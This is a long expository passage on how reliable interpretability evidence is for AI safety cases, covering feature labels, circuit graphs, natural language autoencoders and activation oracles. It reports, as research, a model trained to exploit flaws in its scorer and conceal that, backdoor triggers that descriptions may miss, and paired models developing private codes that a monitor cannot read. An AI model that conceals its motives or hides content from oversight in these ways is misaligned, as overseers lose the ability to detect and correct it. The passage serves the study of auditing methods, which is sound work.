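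In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, although roughly 65 per cent of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the feature displays and labels left out up to 35 per cent of it.

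The autoencoder also missed concepts that the model had. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Failing to find a feature for a dangerous topic therefore does not show that the model lacks the concept. The developer who found no headscarf unit in the passport network had the same problem.

### From top passages to a label

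One of Sonnet's features has the label "Golden Gate Bridge". Its display shows examples from the 20 passages that activated it most strongly, with each token shaded from white to orange by activation strength. The passages mention a park next to the bridge, a plan to see it before sunset, and another structure that people often compare to it. A reader of these passages would choose the same label.

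The feature also activates, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues had a second language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the label for about 1,000 activations. The strongest activations all matched closely, and weaker ones matched less well. The researchers had picked this feature because it was easy to interpret, so a typical feature may fit its label less well.

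Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the feature's weak activations, and each would justify a different label. If activation strength represents the model's confidence that the text is about the bridge, "Golden Gate Bridge" is right. If the feature represents a family of landmarks, with the bridge as the central example, that label is too narrow. The autoencoder may also have failed to separate two features. They argue that weak activations matter less because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. This is reasonable for describing a feature's main role, but an author who writes "the feature was active, so the text mentioned the bridge" would often be wrong.

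The inference "the feature was inactive, so the text did not mention the bridge" depends on how reliably the feature responds to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found this reliability harder to measure. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the feature was the most active one each time.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum value made Claude 3 Sonnet begin to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature influences talk of the bridge, but weaker evidence about what it does in ordinary use, when it never gets that strong.

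Another label was based on experiments as well as a display. One feature responded to a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a computer program, which suggested the label "typo". However, it ignored typos in English prose and responded to division by zero. The team settled on describing it as a feature for a broad variety of errors in code, but said they had not shown that it covered every kind. A label such as "lying" could refer to knowing about lies, being able to lie or actually lying, which the team warns are different things.

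### A neuron with a different meaning in each dataset

Top passages can be misleading even when they all fit the label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT, Google's 2018 language model, followed a different pattern in each dataset. Those from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking documents or cards out of bags and pockets.

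Two people then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from neurons, against 14 per cent of the random sets. But the patterns differed between datasets, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Sets from randomly chosen directions had patterns about as often as those from neurons, at 82 per cent.

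Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Similar sentences are close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, so a clear pattern in a display of them is weak evidence that the direction has a meaning of its own.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find better directions than single neurons, but some single neurons may also be more reliable than BERT's. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that predict one particular next token should behave more consistently, especially when the examples come from varied texts. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. A safety case that cites a label should name the dataset the displayed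 examples came from, because a label based on web pages may not hold for the computer code or medical notes that the model will work with.

### Scoring labels by prediction

No team can read millions of displays, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to score these labels. GPT-4 read passages that activate a neuron and wrote an explanation. Using only the explanation, it then predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each token in a set of passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The project covered about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. The team reported that the explanations were too broad.

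Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 neuron labels that scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6 per cent. They wrote sentences containing words that fitted each label, and the neurons responded to 64 per cent of those words. They also collected text that activated the neurons, and the labels covered only 50 per cent of it. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence, but did respond to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

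Better-scoring labels did no better on these tests, and the correlation between the two measures was −0.1. Huang and colleagues show how this can happen. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten passages, five with top activations and five random ones, and only the random ones could expose the mistake. If *p* is the share of passages that contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

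$$1 - (1 - p)^5$$

If *p* is 0.1 per cent, this chance is about 0.5 per cent, so a label that is half wrong would nearly always get a perfect score.

They then tested whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but set a neuron to the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They did this for groups of neurons whose labels concerned numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though those with number labels did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words had far more effect, which shows that the experiment could detect one.

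The 2023 method's labels describe only what activates a neuron. It would be unfair to fault them for omitting what the neuron does next, but a safety case usually needs that information.

The labels' vague wording also caused problems. More than 30 per cent of the labels contain the phrase "related to". One reads "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, may be a better medium. That would work for a concept like "years between 2000 and 2003", but nobody has a program that defines deception.

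Most researchers now use a cheaper score, for which a language model reads the label and says whether each passage activates the feature. As *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets it out, the score is the share of correct answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Here *M* is the number of passages, *y*ₘ records whether passage *m* activates the feature, ŷₘ is the prediction, and the bold **1** equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses 20 passages per neuron, half of which activate it, so guessing would score 0.5. Its sparse model scores 0.866, and a conventional model that performs equally well on held-out data scores 0.605. The test samples activating passages in proportion to their activation strength, so it would seldom include the weak activations that did not fit "Golden Gate Bridge".

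### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps by randomising the model, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later applied the same test to feature labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the parameters with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had another language model write and score the labels.

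In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. The scores did fall to about chance in a control experiment that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. In an ordinary random network, the word "bridge" always starts from the same vector, and the layers preserve enough of it for an autoencoder to find a "bridge" feature. The random networks' features therefore tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens.

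*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a similar comparison on one Pythia model. The trained version scored only slightly higher than the random one. A label with a high score can correctly describe what activates a feature, but the score does not show that the model learned anything about the concept in the label.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They fixed the encoder or the feature directions at random values, or limited how far the directions could move from a random start. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, labels for the best of these baselines scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder.

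That baseline was only partly random. Its directions could change during training, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction could meet this condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction learned from the data. With the directions completely fixed, one type of autoencoder explained 58 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent after normal training. Training clearly improves the features, but the label score barely reflects this improvement.

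Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were common. If this carries over to language models, autoencoders are most likely to miss features for rare concepts, including the many dangerous topics that rarely appear in ordinary text. The researchers present their results as a criticism of current tests, not of sparse autoencoders themselves, and did not examine the related networks used for circuit diagrams.

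### Building the Dallas graph

In 2025 Anthropic published diagrams of how features influence each other. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes one of the simplest. The prompt is an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains the method.

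**Replacement model.** A language model alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process it at each token. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it works through features that are mostly inactive, but it predicts the output of a calculation instead of copying an activation. Its features at one layer can contribute to all later layers:

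$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here *x* is the activation at layer *ℓ*, *a* the feature strengths, ŷ the predicted MLP output, and JumpReLU a function that sets values below a threshold to zero. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, which determine the concepts that can appear in the graph. On a smaller test model, the replacement with the best transcoder predicted the same next token as the original for 50 per cent of prompts, in a test that excluded prompts the original got wrong or answered with high confidence.

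**Error nodes and fixed attention.** For each prompt, the team adds the transcoder's errors as "error nodes" and copies the original model's attention weights. These steps guarantee that the result matches the original's output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Nobody can interpret an error node, and no arrows lead into one, so a path cannot be traced back beyond it.

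Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a model abbreviates "The National Digital Analytics Group" after a prompt that already supplies the "N". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, but they suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention, which the method does not explain. It could therefore be wrong to conclude from the graph that the model ignored "National".

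**Arrows.** The weight of an arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is the strength of *s* multiplied by a connection weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

In a made-up example, a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.5, so it adds 2. A "capital" feature has strength 3 and connects with a weight of 0.2, so it adds 0.6. The "say Austin" feature receives 2.6 in total before the threshold is applied.

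The circuit diagram for even a short prompt can contain millions of arrows. A program prunes the diagram by removing the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain.

Researchers read the displays, label the important features and group those with related meanings into one box by hand. In the Dallas graph, the boxes have names such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues describe their feature labels as "very rough interpretations". If one feature in the "Texas" box responded mainly to Dallas suburbs, part of the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" would link Dallas to itself, and nobody could see that from the finished diagram. The work is also slow. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*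 reports that annotating activations for the same graph by hand took several days, and proposes comparing how features respond to varied prompts.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model "performs genuine two-step reasoning internally", from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, alongside a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. The graph contains only boxes and weighted arrows, and the words "reasoning" and "step" are the researchers' interpretation. The graph's shape adds little support for that interpretation, because *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* found that a direct route beside an indirect one was unusually common in all 99 graphs it examined, whatever the task. The support for the conclusion comes from the labels on the boxes and from experiments.

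### How often it works and how to test the sentence

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues call them "existence proofs", meaning they show that a mechanism operates in some context. If a developer chose 20 safety-relevant prompts in advance and had the same success rate, about five would yield a usable graph. A safety case that showed only those five would be selective in the same way as one that published only the best of several weld maps.

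An absent feature is just as hard to interpret. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for the rhyme word are sometimes active before the second line begins, which suggests planning. These features appeared in about half the poems studied. In the others, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

To test the Dallas sentence, the researchers fixed their labels and groups before changing the original model's activations. They suppressed each group by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a version of the prompt about Oakland, and the model answered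 "Sacramento".

This last result is much stronger evidence than a heat map that highlights the expected region. If the box marked "Texas" had nothing to do with states, the swap would have been very unlikely to produce the capital of California. The swap shows that these features can determine the answer, but it doesn't show that the model needed them for Dallas. Inserting "California" might produce "Sacramento" even if the model normally linked Dallas directly to Austin. The suppression experiments test more directly whether the model needed the features, though a large negative value is also outside the model's normal range.

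Some agreement between the graph and the experiments is automatic. The researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the graph's direct arrows. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. A safety case author could defend the sentence "On this prompt, replacing the 'Texas' features with the 'California' features changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento", accompanied by a list of the features in each group.

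A reviewer outside Anthropic can open the interactive graph and dispute a label or a grouping, but she cannot repeat the swap without access to Haiku's activations. The software released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) builds such graphs for models with public parameters. For Haiku, the experiments are the best evidence for the sentence, and she has to rely on Anthropic's report of them.

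## Machine-written descriptions of a model's activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a new description, several sentences long, for each activation, whereas a feature label is a few words long and is reused for every prompt on which the feature is active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. It gives a reviewer English sentences instead of a picture to interpret, along with an estimate of how much of the activation those sentences leave out.

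### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from that text alone.

1. The model under study reads a passage, and the researchers record its activation at one token and one layer. For the Claude models, they usually chose a layer two thirds of the way through the network.
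2. They insert the activation into the verbaliser's prompt, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go.
3. The verbaliser writes four or five short snippets of text about it.
4. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off after the chosen layer, reads the snippets but not the original passage.
5. A learned formula converts the reconstructor's final activation into an estimate of the original one.

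Training tries to make the estimate as close as possible to the original. Write *h* for the activation, *z* for the description, AR(*z*) for the reconstructor's estimate, and 𝔼 for the average over many activations and descriptions. The reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

Unmodified copies of the model cannot do either job. The verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on text summaries, as a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one, instructing it to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of the text. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. Opus 4.5 saw only the passages, so its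 summaries are guesses about another model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

Reinforcement learning follows. The verbaliser writes descriptions of an activation, and each earns a reward that is higher when the reconstruction is better:

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

Training makes the verbaliser more likely to produce high-scoring descriptions, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned in the warm start. Without a warm start, some early runs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

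### How much survives the round trip

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from always guessing the average. If that error were 0.50 and the error with descriptions were 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

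An NLA's translation loss is 20 to 40 per cent of the variance. Hardly any other method measures this loss. For example, nobody has a program that redraws the mushroom heat map from the sentence "The method scores the area around the base of the stem highest", so we can't tell how much of the map the sentence preserves.

Some loss is unavoidable, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 130,000 ≈ 17 bits, so a description can carry at most 8,500 bits. An activation of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 64,000 bits. Most of those bits may be unimportant, but variance is a poor guide to which ones matter. If the direction that represents "the user is lying" accounts for 1 per cent of the variance, a description could omit it and still score 0.99. A description that scores 0.7 could omit 30 such directions.

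A rising FVE does not guarantee that descriptions become more useful to an auditor, either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Early in training, the descriptions became better at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model might be using on a mathematics problem. They then became worse at both while reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for rebuilding the activation may have displaced those useful to an auditor.

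A description can also contain information that does not raise its FVE. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation of length 1 that is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. A description that rules out up and down is informative. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor has no better single guess than before, and the expected loss is 2 with or without the description. Training therefore does not reward the verbaliser for including this information.

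FVE measures what the reconstructor can recover, and a human reader may recover less. The researchers also scale every activation to length 1 beforehand, so FVE does not cover anything the model encodes in the original length.

### Rewording a description

If the verbaliser and the reconstructor had developed a hidden code, small changes of wording would ruin the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their snippets and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly. Summarising them in two or three sentences and rewriting them to remove contradictions each lowered it a lot, which the researchers had expected because both changes remove information.

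An author who quotes an NLA description in a safety case will probably shorten and tidy it. Lek and colleagues print a description of a passage about a performer called Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives his real name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but each contains "ell", as "Grizzell" does, so together they may preserve part of the spelling. An editor who kept only one of them for consistency would leave readers with a wrong name and no way to see the shared letters.

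However, hidden codes can develop. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on artificial texts whose content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. It relied on 53 to 89 per cent of the coded statements, while a separately trained reconstructor relied on only 8 to 23 per cent, so the code was private to the pair trained together. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) studied one of several NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. There is no sign of a hidden code in that NLA, where paraphrasing a description did only 2.1 per cent as much damage as substituting the description of a different conversation.

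### True themes and false details

NLAs often confabulate, producing specific but false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check statements about the input text in descriptions from the Opus 4.6 NLA. Statements about themes were correct more often than statements about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the description identified the subject correctly but referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source not mentioned in the passage.

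They also found that true statements were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and that deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The deletion effect was so noisy that they call the reconstructor a weak check on any single statement.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), recommends reading descriptions for themes and confirming findings by other methods. This is sensible, but many safety claims depend on details. For example, the claim that a description has something to do with grading is much weaker than the claim that the model expected the grader to check for a particular flag. Repeated appearances of a theme are also weaker evidence than their count suggests, because activations at neighbouring tokens reflect nearly the same text, and whatever causes an error in the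 verbaliser's description of one may cause the same error in the others.

Lek and colleagues checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One automated judge compared each assertion in a description with the source text. Another received only the description and had to pick the source text's true continuation from ten options.

| Model the NLA describes | Assertions unsupported or contradicted by the text | Correct continuation chosen |
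|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The descriptions therefore contain plenty of information even though the text doesn't support most of their assertions. However, the middle column shows how often assertions lack support in the text, not how often statements about the model's internal state are wrong. If the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" and the description correctly mentioned that plan, the judge would still have to mark it as unsupported, because the plan is not in the text. Nobody has measured the error rate for statements about the model's internal state.

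The evidence on whether training makes confabulation worse is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat during training for the Claude models. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, confabulation and writing defects rose as the FVE rose. Their remedy, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing down the whole range of activations that fit it. For Gemma-3-12B, it reduced the share of assertions that were unsupported or contradicted from 77.8 to 60.8 per cent.

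Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true statements during the last 50 training steps, which made the checkable statements more accurate. When they applied it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The reward covers only statements that a judge can check against the text, so it does not correct statements about plans and beliefs. A reader who notices fewer obvious mistakes may start to trust those statements too.

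### What the reconstruction score rewards

The training goal does not require the sentences to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) illustrates this with an invented description in which a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. An auditor cares about the decision, but deleting it from the description might not change the reconstruction score. Replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

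Another reading of the deletion tests is that the reconstructor may respond to how close a statement is to the topic, since true statements are usually the closest. This would explain why deleting a false statement on a related topic did more harm than deleting one on an unrelated topic. Every deleted statement was about the input text, so the tests did not cover statements about what the model was doing.

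In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) gave one NLA a warm start on deliberately bad guesses about the text. It reconstructed activations almost as accurately as normal NLAs did, although only 0.7 per cent of its statements were plausible, meaning true of the text (for example, that a passage about greyhounds is about dogs). Reinforcement learning had raised that share from 0.08 per cent, while in the normal NLAs the share fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent. The truth in the descriptions seems to come mainly from the warm start, which trains an NLA on another model's guesses about the text. If these results carry over to larger models, a high FVE is almost no evidence that a description is true (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

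Two studies tested individual statements in the NLA's descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B activations. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific statements, one at a time, with false alternatives and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2 per cent of them. This is a lower bound, because the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If it missed other content equally often, the true figure would be about 7.5 per cent.

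Denamganaï used the reconstructor to choose between descriptions by checking which one produced an estimate closer to the real activation. The right description produced the closer estimate in all 320 comparisons with a description from another conversation. When the alternative was the same description with one statement changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original produced the closer estimate only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result is compatible with guessing.

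This second result may be too pessimistic, because Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original description was true. Most assertions from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA have no support in the text, according to figures from Lek and colleagues, so some of the comparisons were probably between two false statements, and nothing in the activation would favour either. A better test would use only statements already confirmed against the conversation. Qwen2.5-7B is also the smallest of the four models in the table and has the worst confabulation rate, so these two studies may be weak evidence about the NLAs for Claude.

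### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Editing a description and watching the model's behaviour tests more than the reconstruction score does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They then took these steps:

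1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" throughout the description.
2. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

3. They added this difference to the model's real activation at the line break, with *α* setting its strength:

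$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

4. They let the model finish the couplet.

When the intervention was strong enough, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The reported success rate was roughly half. Some completions were odd, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description consistently changed the rhyme in Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, but did not change it in Opus.

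The experiment tests only the words the researchers changed. Suppose the original description's reconstruction has strengths of 3 for "rabbit", 0 for "mouse" and 1 for "white jacket", and the edited one has 0, 3 and 1. The difference is −3, 3 and 0, so "white jacket" cancels out. The real description included "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. A successful edit therefore supports only the description's statement about the rhyme.

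The edit could also have worked by making the word "mouse" more likely, as the researchers acknowledge. They tried to rule this out with another prompt, in which the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, and adding the resulting difference to the activation, made odd answers more common, although this edit did not insert the answer itself.

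Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same result would follow if the activation held a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The behaviour was also brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. It is safest to report the change to the activation and the change in the answers without using the word "belief".

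### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could recognise what a passage is about and infer what a model would probably think of it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined earlier methods of describing activations in words. On some of the usual tests, it seemed that the verbaliser could have worked out everything in the descriptions from the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model with the full text would do well on all the tests of the Claude NLAs, so those tests have the same weakness.

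The best reply comes from cases where the text is the same but the model differs. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used copies of a model that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three such copies processed identical text, and the same verbaliser, built for the original model, gave three different answers, so the differences could not have come from the text.

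Bazzani and Mossing give a weaker reply. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and a writer's native language. Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of the activations at four to eight points in the text than when given the text itself, for almost all of the 32 prompt wordings they tried. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text, so the text already contained the information and the descriptions made it usable by a weaker model. Mossing works at Anthropic and co-wrote the original NLA paper, so this is not an independent test.

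Anthropic's own test with a hidden motive is harder to interpret. Researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal that it did so. Its training data included reports of a fictitious Oxford study that listed the flaws. According to Anthropic, automated auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, while auditors without an NLA did so in less than 3 per cent. Some of the NLA's descriptions referred directly to the Oxford study.

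But the researchers had built the verbaliser from the misaligned model, so the verbaliser had also learned about the study. A mention of the study could come from the verbaliser's own memory rather than the activation. An auditor who only wants a lead can ignore this possibility, but a safety case author who writes "The model was representing the study at this token" has to consider it. The author could test for it by giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If the verbaliser still mentioned the study, the statement would have little support.

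Some words also appear in descriptions regardless of what the activation contains. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used similar secret-word models, and when the secret word was something else, 40 per cent of the descriptions still mentioned "book". If "book" appeared in 90 per cent of descriptions when it was the secret word, a mention would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. For a word with the same hit rate but a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, the ratio would be 45. An assessor therefore needs the false-positive rate for each term she wants to cite, such as "test" or "deception".

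### Asking an activation a question

An assessor can't choose which topics an NLA describes, so its description may leave out the one they are interested in. Activation oracles (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) are language models trained to answer questions about an activation. Their training includes classification tasks, questions about a model's hidden instructions, and predicting the words before or after the point where the researchers recorded the activations.

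A question can suggest its own answer. An oracle asked "Is the model aware that it is being tested?" can answer yes from the wording alone. An NLA that mentions testing does so without that hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalisers into oracles and found that rewording a question changed the scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle, given a query about bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

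Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, also list hallucination and vagueness as problems. They changed the training in four ways and report that the oracles became much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

Oracles do not indicate how confident they are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate their confidence on the secret-word task. For free-text answers, the best method was to sample twenty answers and see how many agreed. Tuning the estimate took only five secret words with known answers. Nobody has a similar set of known answers for whether a model believes it is being tested, so an assessor would have to assume that the estimate also works for that question.

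### Content that words may not reach

A model may represent something that a description of its activations does not mention. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and reports oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar concern about NLAs, using the example of a backdoor, a hidden phrase that triggers bad behaviour. A model might be unable to state the phrase even if other techniques can detect it inside the model. Verbalisers are adapted from the model they describe, so they might be unable to state it either. The researchers call this concern speculative and have not seen it cause problems in their audits.

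The choice of layer also matters. In the test with the hidden motive, descriptions from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of Haiku 3.5 referred to flaws in the scoring system. Descriptions from NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned the individual habits that resulted. Bazzani and Mossing found that six secret words came up more reliably when they fed their NLA with activations from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on. An NLA that read 28 layers at once roughly matched or outperformed the standard one on most tests.

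The compute an NLA needs also limits how much of a transcript it can cover. It produces about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. On longer transcripts, an auditor has to choose which parts to look at and may miss the relevant activation.

Even with a complete and accurate description of every activation, an assessor might be unable to predict how the model would behave in a different situation. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment on predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, in which several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done in other situations. Most safety claims are about how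 a model would respond to prompts that nobody has yet written.

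## Internal evidence in the release assessments of Claude models

Descriptions of a model's activations can suggest why it did something odd, though they may not predict what it will do next. Anthropic used NLAs this way in early 2026, when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It reports such assessments in system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities, test results and risks.

### A tool result that the model left out

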